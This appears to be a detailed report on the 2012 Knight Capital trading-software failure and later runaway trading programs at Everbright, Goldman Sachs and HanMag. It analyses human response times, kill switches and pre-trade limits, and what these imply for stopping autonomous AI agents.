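# Knight Capital and other automated trading failures as evidence of how fast autonomous systems can cause losses

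## How automated trading works and why its failures matter for AI agents

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, sent millions of unintended orders to stock exchanges in about 45 minutes. The next day, Knight Capital (2012) reported a loss of roughly $440 million, which it raised to $461.1 million in its third-quarter results to include later costs.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that senior staff saw large, unplanned positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. Human rogue traders such as Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings Bank in 1995, hid their losses for months or years. Nobody hid the losses at Knight, yet managers who could see the damage on their screens still took 45 minutes to stop it. The case is therefore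 relevant to autonomous systems outside stock trading, because it shows that losses can build up faster than people can stop them even when the losses are visible.

### Brokers, market makers and positions

When people buy shares online, their order goes to a broker, a firm that handles trades for customers, rather than directly to a stock exchange. The broker decides where to send the order, according to the SEC's *Executing an Order*. It may choose an exchange or a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock at publicly quoted prices. Knight worked as both a broker and a market maker on a large scale. Online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade sent it their customers' orders, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares.

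An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares, often with a limit on the price. The exchange's computers keep a list of waiting orders, called the order book, and match buyers with sellers. Each match is called an execution, or fill. Market makers hope to earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices.

*Market Makers in Financial Markets*, Poser's primer for the New York Stock Exchange, gives an example of an order book. Traders are bidding for 500 shares at $100.00 and another 100 at $99.98, while the lowest asking price is $100.02. A seller then offers 1,000 shares at $99.98 or better. Six hundred sell at once, 500 at $100.00 and 100 at $99.98, and the remaining 400 stay in the book, offered at $99.98. The order has pushed the price down. Traders call this price impact, and it grows with the size of the order relative to the waiting bids.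 A market maker that bought 300 of those shares at $100.00 now owns stock that the seller is still offering at $99.98.

Those 300 shares are the market maker's position. A firm is long in a security it owns and short in one it has sold without owning and therefore owes. Its gross position is the sum of its long and short positions, so a firm that is long $3 million of one stock and short $2 million of another has a gross position of $5 million. The two positions do not cancel out, because the first stock can fall while the second rises.

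A program can lose money without making a bad forecast. If it buys at the sellers' price and sells at the buyers' price, it loses the spread on every round trip, which is two cents a share in Poser's book. If it buys in bulk, it also drives up the price it pays, and the firm must later sell shares it never wanted, probably at a worse price.

### One order from customer to fill

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares of a company for up to $50.50 each. One exchange has 200 shares for sale at $50.48, and another has 300 at $50.49. (The prices are Poser's; the split between exchanges is a hypothetical addition.)

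The broker's systems pass the customer's order to an order router, the software that determines where to send an order and how to split it. The router splits the customer's order, called the parent order, into two child orders, and sends one for 200 shares to the first exchange and one for 300 to the second. Each exchange matches its child order with the waiting seller and reports the execution back. The router adds up the executed shares and stops when the total reaches 500, which fills the parent order. The customer has paid $25,243, and the broker holds no position.

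If a router filling a 500-share order does not count the shares already traded, it keeps sending orders, and every share after the 500th belongs to the firm. This is essentially what went wrong at Knight, where 212 parent orders led to some 4 million executions.

Poser distinguishes algorithms that carry out an order from automated strategies that also create their own orders. Knight's router was the first kind, and it did not pick stocks or forecast prices. Software without sophisticated judgement can therefore cause a loss of this size if it is faulty, fast and permitted to send orders.

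Trading at this speed was fairly new when Knight failed. Until about ten years earlier, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), most exchange trading in the United States ran on paper and telephones. Clerks wrote orders down and passed them on, and at each step a person who knew the going price could ask whether someone had written a wrong digit. Some mistakes still got through. Automation removed those people from the path of the order. The Chicago Fed recommended replacing them with automated checks at every step, overseen by people.

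### Three kinds of protection

The protections that have grown up since then act at different points, and it is worth keeping them apart.

A pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the market. The trading firm's software compares the order with a set bound and rejects it if it falls outside. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, describes the common limits: a maximum order size, a maximum position for the day, and a maximum distance from the current price. Brokers and exchanges can run similar checks later. A cap on order size stops a clerk who types a million instead of a thousand, but not a program that sends a million small orders. A cap on the total position can catch that program, provided it counts orders still waiting in the market as well as those already filled, as FIA recommends.

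A kill switch blocks all new orders from a trader, a program or a firm, and usually cancels those still waiting to be filled. Some versions allow orders that would shrink the position, which is sensible because a firm cut off from the market still owns whatever its program bought.

Exchanges run circuit breakers, which respond to price moves. The SEC's glossary entry *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current American rules. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. A 20% fall at any time closes the market until the next day. Individual stocks also have price bands that extend at least 5% above and below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

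A circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock for everyone but doesn't disconnect the faulty program. In an August 2012 statement, which the law firm CMS (2012) quoted, SEC chair Mary Schapiro credited such pauses with limiting the effect of Knight's orders on some individual stocks. Knight's router meanwhile kept trading others. A program that buys steadily without moving the price much never triggers a circuit breaker. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect an out-of-control algorithm with a large price impact, but not one that built up positions slowly.

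### Stops that need a person and stops that do not

Across these three kinds, some stops happen automatically, while others happen only when somebody decides on them. This distinction is important to much of the later evidence.

The relevant measure for a manual stop is response time, from the first harmful action to the halt. The program keeps trading while someone notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, decides that stopping is better than carrying on, and then stops it. An automatic stop instead compares two numbers, which a computer can do before the next order goes out.

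Pre-trade limits and circuit breakers are automatic, while kill switches can be manual or automatic. FIA treats kill switches as manual, a last resort that rests on a "qualitative decision", and adds that good pre-trade limits might make them redundant. But a firm can also set one to trigger automatically at a threshold, as Knight had done for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, and the SEC found that it relied entirely on people to monitor it.

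FIA also describes a mixed design, the repeated automated execution limit, which switches a strategy off after a set number of fills and keeps it off until an authorised person turns it back on. A person is still in charge, but if they respond slowly, the firm misses some trades instead of suffering a growing loss. This seems to be the most useful idea in the FIA guide for other kinds of autonomous systems.

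Not every stop is automatic, partly because checks take time and trading firms compete on speed. In the Chicago Fed's study, most of the firms that built their own systems said they ran fewer checks on some strategies to keep them fast. Automatic stops can also cause harm. Many exchanges will cancel a firm's waiting orders if its connection drops, but FIA wants this to remain optional because losing those orders increases the risk for some firms. FIA also warns that a cap on the number of messages should never block a request to cancel an order.

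### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. Each had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change things in the outside world through its tools, and handle loosely worded tasks of different kinds. In practice, the second requirement meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. The index notes that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot typically causes harm when a person acts on what it has written.

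People compare AI agents with trading software because both can carry out consequential actions faster than anyone can review them one by one.

Automated trading failures support more than one comparison with AI. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a large sell order in stock-index futures and the selling by fast trading algorithms that followed sent American share prices down and up again within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control over AI, because markets had taken years to hand trading over to machines and then fell in minutes. That comparison involves many programs reacting to one another. At Knight, one firm's software sent orders that nobody intended, which supports a narrower comparison with a single agent that malfunctions while its owner watches.

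Automated trading and AI agents have begun to merge. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 accounts at the broker Robinhood through which AI agents could trade by September 2026. The paper also examines 15 published designs for trading agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and finds that none describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model to respond. Besides manual and automatic stops, there may therefore be stops that depend on the model, which may itself be at fault.

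Requiring a person to approve each trade does not limit the loss either. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 AI systems for trading options, which are contracts that give one side the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory human step. Thirteen of the 26 could make trades with no limit on the possible loss, for example by selling someone the right to buy shares that the customer did not own and might have to obtain at any price. Two of those thirteen required the customer to approve every order, but a customer who approves such a trade without understanding it is exposed to the same loss as one who was never asked.

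### The evidence and what it can show

Regulators' case reports are the best source on how automated trading failures happen, because investigators with access to a firm's logs and staff can reconstruct which line of code ran and who saw what. But regulators write these reports to establish that a firm broke a rule, so the reports emphasize missing controls. They also cover only failures large enough to investigate. Knight settled its case without admitting or denying the findings.

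Interviews and supervisory reviews partly correct for this, because they include firms that had no spectacular failures. The Chicago Fed's researchers interviewed more than 30 vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange professionals. Two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money had experienced at least one errant algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange. If errant algorithms were that common and ruinous losses that rare, most of the incidents must have done little financial damage, through either good controls or luck. It is hard to tell which from interviews, which also depend on what firms are willing to disclose.

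Analysts can use market records and calculations to break a loss down into how long the program ran, how much it bought, and how far prices moved against it. This breakdown matters because an average loss per minute may hide changes in the rate during the episode. Studies of people who supervise machines add estimates of how long people take to notice a problem and decide what to do, although participants in an experiment are not watching their employer lose money.

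Simulations can directly test one safeguard at a time. Wang and Saxena recorded how three language models traded a single position, then filled an artificial market with agents that made decisions the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. The pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model did prevent the crash. These results are suggestive, but they come from a simulated market.

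Incidents with AI agents are the most direct evidence of how fast autonomous systems can cause losses, but they are also the least well documented. They are recent, and the account often comes from the company that built the agent or the user who lost something. Few have had an official investigation like the one that followed Knight's failure on 1 August 2012, which is a large part of why this report studies Knight so closely.

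## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's failure began with a routine software update. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors' orders, and Knight had to change its systems so that its customers could take part. *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012) pointed out that the exchange meant the scheme partly to take business from Knight. The firm therefore had good reason to be ready on the first day.

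Knight had less than a month between the programme's regulatory approval on 3 July 2012 and its opening on 1 August. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes* (2012) reported a complaint that the exchange had launched the programme all at once instead of first trying it on a few test stocks, as exchanges usually do with a new trading system. But Knight's rivals faced the same schedule and do not appear to have had similar trouble, so the schedule alone does little to explain Knight's failure.

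Most of what the public knows about events inside the firm comes from the SEC's order of October 2013. Press reports from August 2012 add accounts from the exchange and some claims by unnamed insiders. These reports do not always agree with the SEC's findings or with one another.

### Old code on one server

Knight's order router, SMARS, generally accounted for 1% or more of all trading in listed American shares. It contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003. The SEC did not explain Power Peg's purpose. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that draws on second-hand reports from Knight insiders, describes it as a tool for market makers. Power Peg held an order at a fixed price and renewed it each time somebody traded against it, until a set number of shares had traded.

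Knight left the Power Peg code on its servers after 2003, and other parts of the router could still call it. In 2005 the firm moved Power Peg's share counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps to use it in another application, but did not retest Power Peg afterwards. This did no harm for seven years because no order triggered the function.

For the 2012 update, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no field in each order that controls how the router handles it. The flag had once switched on Power Peg, but "yes" would now mark an order for the NYSE programme. The programmers intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. The flag would work as intended on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

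SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and the SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to do so, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code.

The SEC argued that a simple double-check could have averted the episode. This seems right, since the checker would only have needed to confirm that eight servers held the same software. Using a new flag might also have been enough. The eighth server would presumably have mishandled or rejected orders carrying a flag it did not recognize, inconveniencing a few customers.

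### Why the router kept sending orders

When Knight still used Power Peg, the share counter stopped the code from sending more child orders once a parent order was full. After 2005 the counter no longer did this, so the code would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's order-handling system recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not send that information to SMARS.

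The SEC found that the defective code processed 212 parent orders, all small and from retail customers. They led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares, an average of about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares per parent order.

The average execution was about 100 shares, so the fault was visible only in the total across orders, and a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all of them through.

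### From the first e-mail to the last order

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of Knight staff as SMARS processed customer orders that were eligible for the NYSE programme but meant for trading before the market opened. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

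Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the SEC found that staff generally did not review them. It concluded that the firm could have prevented the failure by including them in its monitoring. This claim is weaker than the one about the double-check, because the SEC did not report how many such messages arrived on a normal day, and a reader would have had to know that a function retired nine years earlier should not appear in an error message. The e-mails would have been more useful after 9:30, when staff were searching for the cause, because they named both the router and the function, but nobody used them then either.

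When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders without stopping. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared NYSE trading volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. These figures cover all stocks on the exchange, so Knight's trading in about 150 of them was large enough to noticeably raise the total.

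Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the first call at about 9:35. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012) reports instead that it took about ten minutes to establish that the orders came from Knight, and another ten for Knight to find their source within the firm. On any of these accounts, Knight knew that it had a serious problem for at least half of the 45 minutes.

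At the open, senior staff watched positions build up in an internal account called the 33 Account. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order went into this account, so once the order was full, every further execution went there. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly trace the new ones. Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that staff looked through eight sets of software before they worked out what had happened.

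Knight had no plan for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because those servers went back to the old router code, which still contained Power Peg. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, so the fault that had affected one server could now occur on all eight.

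Returning to the previous version was a reasonable idea. It is a standard remedy when a system fails on the day it gets new software, and it works if the new software is at fault. But the fault at Knight was in the previous version. The team also didn't disconnect the router from the exchanges before making the change, so it discovered its misdiagnosis through live trading.

It is unclear how much the removal added to the loss, because the SEC did not report when it happened or which trades came before and after it. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss*, a reconstruction with a simulator, labels each number as an SEC finding or an assumption and lets the user choose the time of the removal. The rise in volume up to 9:58 would fit a fault that spread from one server to several, but volume had been rising since the open, so this is only a guess.

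When the orders stopped, after about 45 minutes, Knight was long roughly $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short roughly $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors who traded these stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

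### The controls Knight had

Knight's customer interface, order management system and system for filling orders internally all checked for erroneous orders. But these checks came before SMARS, the software that sent orders to the exchanges, and the 212 orders that passed through them were genuine. The error arose inside SMARS. In the SEC's view, Knight should also have had a control after SMARS, such as one that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. Because 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a very loose limit on the difference would have been enough to detect the fault, without any understanding of its cause.

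SMARS had a price cap that stopped the router from buying at more than 9.5% above the lowest price on offer across American exchanges, or selling at more than 9.5% below the highest bid, with both prices taken when the parent order arrived. The cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this type. Even if it had applied, it would have been only a partial remedy, because a program can buy a great deal of stock without exceeding a price cap.

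Knight's most relevant limit was a maximum gross position of $2 million on the 33 Account. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. The limit had no effect because Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Some trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market. Knight had no firm-wide limit that would automatically stop new orders.

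PMON, Knight's risk-monitoring tool, relied on people watching it and displayed positions only after the trades had taken place. It did not show account limits or raise an alarm when an account passed its limit, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to remember the $2 million limit to know that the account had exceeded it. PMON also lagged when trading was heavy, so it became less useful as the emergency grew, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate. A better screen alone would probably not have made much difference, because senior staff saw the positions at the open. They lacked an explanation for the positions and a rule about what to do without one.

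The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A technician who took the router offline would have interrupted customers' business on the first day of an important new programme, without knowing whether it was at fault.

The automatic shutdown in one of Knight's other trading groups may not have existed in August 2012. The SEC described it in the present tense in an October 2013 footnote and did not say when Knight introduced it. If it was already running, Knight had the right kind of control, but on a different part of the business.

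### An earlier loss and its narrow repair

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a similar but smaller failure ten months earlier. One weekend in October 2011, the firm used test data to rehearse recovering from a disaster. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to generate automatic quotes, the prices at which it offered to buy and sell.

The firm restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after an execution, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery list. The second change was an automatic stop. Knight had recognised that a quoting program working from bad data should not be able to continue by itself. But according to the SEC, it did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, whatever the cause.

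The SEC concluded that Knight reacted too narrowly to the mix-up over test data, with changes meant to prevent that exact problem from recurring. There is some hindsight in this criticism, since a test-data error on one desk does not obviously point to dead code in an order router. But in both cases, nothing outside the faulty program could stop it. If Knight had reviewed its systems for that weakness, it would eventually have reached SMARS.

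Knight reviewed its controls before the SEC's market access rule began to take effect in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Knight's compliance department talked to business and technology staff, listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the rule. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

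This mistake is easy to make because an inventory of controls can show that every control works and still miss a place where there is none. Daniel Hawke, head of the SEC's market abuse unit, wanted brokers instead to look at each component of each system and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013).

A more basic problem with the later reviews was that Knight did not have an accurate list of its own systems. The compliance department's September 2011 description left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. A revised draft in January 2012 covered parts of that group's business but omitted the Lead Market Making desk, which had lost $7.5 million in October. Knight did not add the desk until July 2012. Reviewers spent much of their time filling these gaps before they could evaluate anything. They also disagreed about their task. Some thought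 the written procedures required them to judge whether the controls were good enough, while others thought they only had to confirm that the controls existed.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, signed the annual certificate required by the rule. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error, and that Joyce and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements believed the controls were in order.

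### Cancelled trades and the sale to Goldman Sachs

Stopping the router ended the orders, but Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares and had sold billions more that it did not own. The quickest way to undo these positions would have been for the exchange to cancel the trades.

The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks between 9:30 and 10:15 and cancelled trades in only six of them, according to The Trade. The six were Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. In the statement that CMS quoted, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said that "clearly defined rules" had guided the exchanges in deciding which trades they could cancel. The SEC had introduced those rules after the flash crash of 2010.

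Joyce telephoned Schapiro that afternoon, raised the rules on erroneous trades and said he hoped for some flexibility, Arab News reported. Schapiro gave no view during the call. The SEC held to its rules, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Its decision is defensible because the other party to each of Knight's trades had bought or sold in good faith and might since have made further trades that relied on it.

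The exchange's circuit breakers also halted only a few stocks that morning. Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings* reported halts in at least six, including China Cord Blood, which had risen by more than 150%, Kronos Worldwide (up 19%), Trinity Industries (up 17%) and CoreLogic (down more than 11%). Of these four, the exchange cancelled trades only in China Cord Blood. A price could therefore move enough to trigger a halt, and Knight could still be left with the shares it had bought before the halt.

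The firm then had to sell the positions, but its executives were reluctant to do so on the open market, where large sales would have pushed prices against them again. The Markets Are Open's *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012) relayed a CNBC report that they waited until trading ended at 4 p.m. and then looked for a single buyer. Goldman Sachs bought the positions that evening in one block, at a discount.

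Knight Capital Group (2012) reported the $440 million as its realised loss from trading out of the whole erroneous position. CNBC described it as what Goldman charged for the transaction, which is probably misleading. Such a loss includes both the money Knight lost by driving prices up as it bought and down as it sold, and the discount Goldman demanded for taking the shares. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, stressed the first, and no public figure separates the two.

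The familiar phrase "$440 million in 45 minutes" is slightly inaccurate. Knight acquired the positions in 45 minutes, but the amount of the loss was not final until Knight sold them some hours later.

### Why there are two figures for the loss

The $440 million loss that Knight first announced was before tax. Joyce told clients it would be about $270 million after tax, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Knight Says Company May Suffer More Losses from Trade Error*. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) broke the later pre-tax figure of $461.1 million down into $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees related to the event.

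Nearly all of the increase came from a higher figure for the trading loss, and very little from fees. The SEC's figure of more than $460 million is close to Knight's revised total. The SEC attributed the whole sum to the unwanted positions, which is only a few million dollars more than Knight's own figure for them.

### The rescue, the merger and the penalty

The loss was larger than Knight's revenue in the previous quarter, $289 million. Its shares fell by 32% on the Wednesday of the failure and by another 63% on Thursday, to $2.58. But an analyst at JP Morgan put the loss at about 30% of shareholders' equity, which suggests that Knight's assets were still worth much more than its debts.

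The immediate danger to Knight was the loss of customer orders, which a market maker depends on. Several large brokers had stopped sending them. Knight usually handled about 20% of market-making in Apple shares, but by midday on Friday it handled 2%, according to Arab News. Knight later acknowledged that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business.

Knight found emergency funds to get through Friday and arranged a longer-term rescue over the weekend. On Monday 6 August, Jefferies, Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade invested $400 million in return for preferred shares. These were convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, or 73% of the company. Knight's customers were already coming back by then, and its share of trading in Apple soon returned to 19.4%.

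Getco, a high-speed trading firm that was both a competitor of Knight and one of its rescuers, temporarily took over Knight's duties as official market maker for more than 500 stocks on the NYSE. In December it agreed to combine with Knight, with Getco's chief executive, Daniel Coleman, to run the new company. FX Markets' *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2* valued the deal at roughly $1.4 billion. KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013) announced its completion on 1 July 2013, eleven months after the trading failure.

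The failure led to an IBM review of Knight's processes and to substantial changes to its executive team and risk management, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

On 16 October 2013, the SEC settled its case against Knight, the first it had brought under the market access rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to examine how the firm installed software, how it controlled its routers, whether firm-wide limits could block orders, and how it responded to incidents. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling, because many of the router's orders sold shares that the firm had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, and it probably did no more than the loss to persuade other brokers to inspect their routers.

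### Where later accounts differ from the SEC's findings

The SEC's order came more than a year after the failure, so other explanations had time to spread. On the day of the failure, traders quoted by KALW (2012), a public radio station, suspected that a computer algorithm had duplicated trades, and they contrasted this with earlier cases in which the problem was confined to one server. Knight's system had in fact duplicated trades, and its problem was also confined to one server, at least until the technology team removed the new code.

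Nanex, a market-data company, had a more elaborate theory. It believed that Knight had accidentally released a test program into the live market. In the laboratory, this program would send buy and sell orders to Knight's new market-making software to test how the software reacted. It would not need to track its position, because no real money was involved. TraderPlanet reposted the theory and International Business Times reported it. The Register's *Bad algorithm lost 440 million dollars* (2012) gave a related version, in which Knight was running a test on a few stocks at prices that should never have led to a trade.

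The SEC found no test program, but Nanex had described the behaviour quite well, because Power Peg was sending orders without counting the results. From outside the firm, Power Peg and a test program would have looked much alike. Some people may also have confused the August failure with one in October 2011, which did involve test data.

Later accounts differ on the details. Bad.Technology's *Knight Capital Loses $440 Million in 45 Minutes From Misdeployed Trading Algorithm* reports that Knight had nine servers, and *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports ten. In the second account, one server was down for maintenance during the update, and an installation script failed to reach it but reported success. The SEC found eight servers and a technician who did not copy the code. The difference in server count matters little, but the script, if it existed, would have misled a second technician who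 relied on its report. The double-check that the SEC recommended would then have worked only if that technician had inspected the servers directly.

One of the discrepancies is between two SEC documents. The press release refers to more than 4 million orders, while the formal order refers to millions of orders and 4 million executions.

The claim that Knight had no kill switch matters most for judging how people respond to a runaway program. Its best-known source is the headline of an article by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, published two days after the failure. The article itself reported only that people in the industry were asking where the off switch was, and that Knight had not answered. The SEC later found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. Knight may therefore have had a switch but no clear instructions for using it.

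It is also uncertain who stopped the orders. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the firm used a kill switch at 10:15. The *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Slashdot says that the NYSE called Knight several times, then decided to shut the firm off itself. The SEC referred only to the time at which "Knight stopped sending the orders". If the *Journal*'s sources were right, Knight's staff never decided to stop, and without the exchange the orders would have continued for more than 45 minutes.

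## Other firms whose trading programs ran out of control

In the 16 months after Knight's failure, trading programs ran out of control at three more firms: Everbright Securities in Shanghai, Goldman Sachs in New York and HanMag Securities in Seoul. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order, and an algorithm sold shares across Europe for almost 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order. Of these four firms, HanMag went bankrupt and the others survived, although HanMag stopped its program much sooner than Citigroup did.

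### Everbright Securities

On the morning of 16 August 2013, Everbright was trading exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Its software searched for gaps between the price of a fund and the value of the shares inside it. The trader in charge could spend up to 80 million yuan that day, a limit that a reviewer had entered before trading began.

One part of Everbright's trading software generated orders and another sent them to the exchange. At 11:05:08 the first part malfunctioned and generated 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. The second part should have checked them against the available funds, but this check did not work for rapid market orders, which buy at whatever price sellers are asking, so it sent them all to the exchange. Everbright gave this account in an announcement two days later, and *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case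 on weak internal controls by Zhang Qiang of Northwest Normal University, recounts it.

The orders came to 23.4 billion yuan, and Everbright bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013). The purchases were about 90 times the trader's limit. Like Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account, this limit was sensible, but the software that sent the orders did not enforce it.

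The Shanghai Composite index rose by 5.96% in about two minutes. The exchange's staff traced the buying to Everbright at 11:06 and telephoned the firm at 11:07, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. The managers they reached were out of the office or knew too little to help. In Everbright's account, the trader noticed the abnormal purchases, also at 11:07, then cancelled the outstanding orders and shut down the order generator. The headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that the shutdown was less orderly than Everbright described.

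The trader responded quickly, in two minutes, but the software had finished generating the orders almost two minutes earlier, so the trader could only cancel those the exchange had not yet filled. The type of order may have limited the damage more than the trader did. Each order could trade only at the five best prices on offer, and the exchange automatically cancelled the rest. This could explain why Everbright bought less than a third of what its program had ordered.

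Around midday, Everbright's managers agreed to protect the firm against a fall in the shares by selling index futures and ETFs, while other investors still did not know why the market had jumped. The board secretary publicly denied that there had been an error, and the firm did not disclose it until about 2:20 p.m. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, ruled that the sales were insider trading. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) put the profit at 87.2 million yuan. The CSRC confiscated it and added a fine of five times as much, for a total of 523 million yuan, and banned four executives from the industry for life. The penalty was based on what people did after the program had stopped, so its size does not measure the damage the program caused.

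The CSRC blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in a statement quoted by WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Zhang also repeats a report that inspectors found Everbright's programmers had altered the order software overnight after the incident. If that is true, the technical explanation for Everbright's failure is less certain than the one for Knight's.

### Mispriced options at Goldman Sachs and HanMag

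Four days after Everbright's failure, Goldman Sachs had a similar one that affected prices instead of quantities. Goldman had introduced new software to match its own options orders with those of customers. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned contingent orders, which should have waited for a condition to be met, into live orders priced at $1 each. Before the market opened, Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour. Within minutes of the opening, they led to trades in about 1.5 million options contracts.

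Goldman had automatic controls that could have stopped many of these orders. One checked each order's price against an acceptable range, but the firm used a much wider range before the market opened than during normal hours. The normal range would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Another control blocked outgoing messages when there were too many. It seems to have worked, but an employee lifted several of the blocks. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly explained its policy on these blocks to the staff responsible for them. The firm could presumably have withdrawn the waiting orders at no cost until the market opened.

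The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013), a news report reposted by Better Markets, cites unnamed sources for the loss figure and for the cancellation of roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts on two of the exchanges. The SEC's announcement includes neither figure, so both are less reliable than the rest of the account.

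HanMag was a small derivatives broker that bought a licence for automated trading software in March 2013. On 12 December, an employee entering the day's settings made a mistake in an interest-rate calculation. The formula should have divided the remaining days by 365, but the employee entered zero, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. The software had no limit on how much it would pay or how little it would accept. In one case, HanMag could have sold an option for 32.5 points or bought it for 34.55, but its program offered to sell at 0.51 and buy at 62.65.

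HanMag, which had only about 20 billion won of equity, lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, according to *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (Song, 2014). The broker counted 36,100 mistaken orders, according to the Financial Times' *South Korea exchange rushes to implement 'kill switch'*. A Korea Exchange executive later spoke of 39,000 trades. Both numbers could be right, because one order can lead to several trades.

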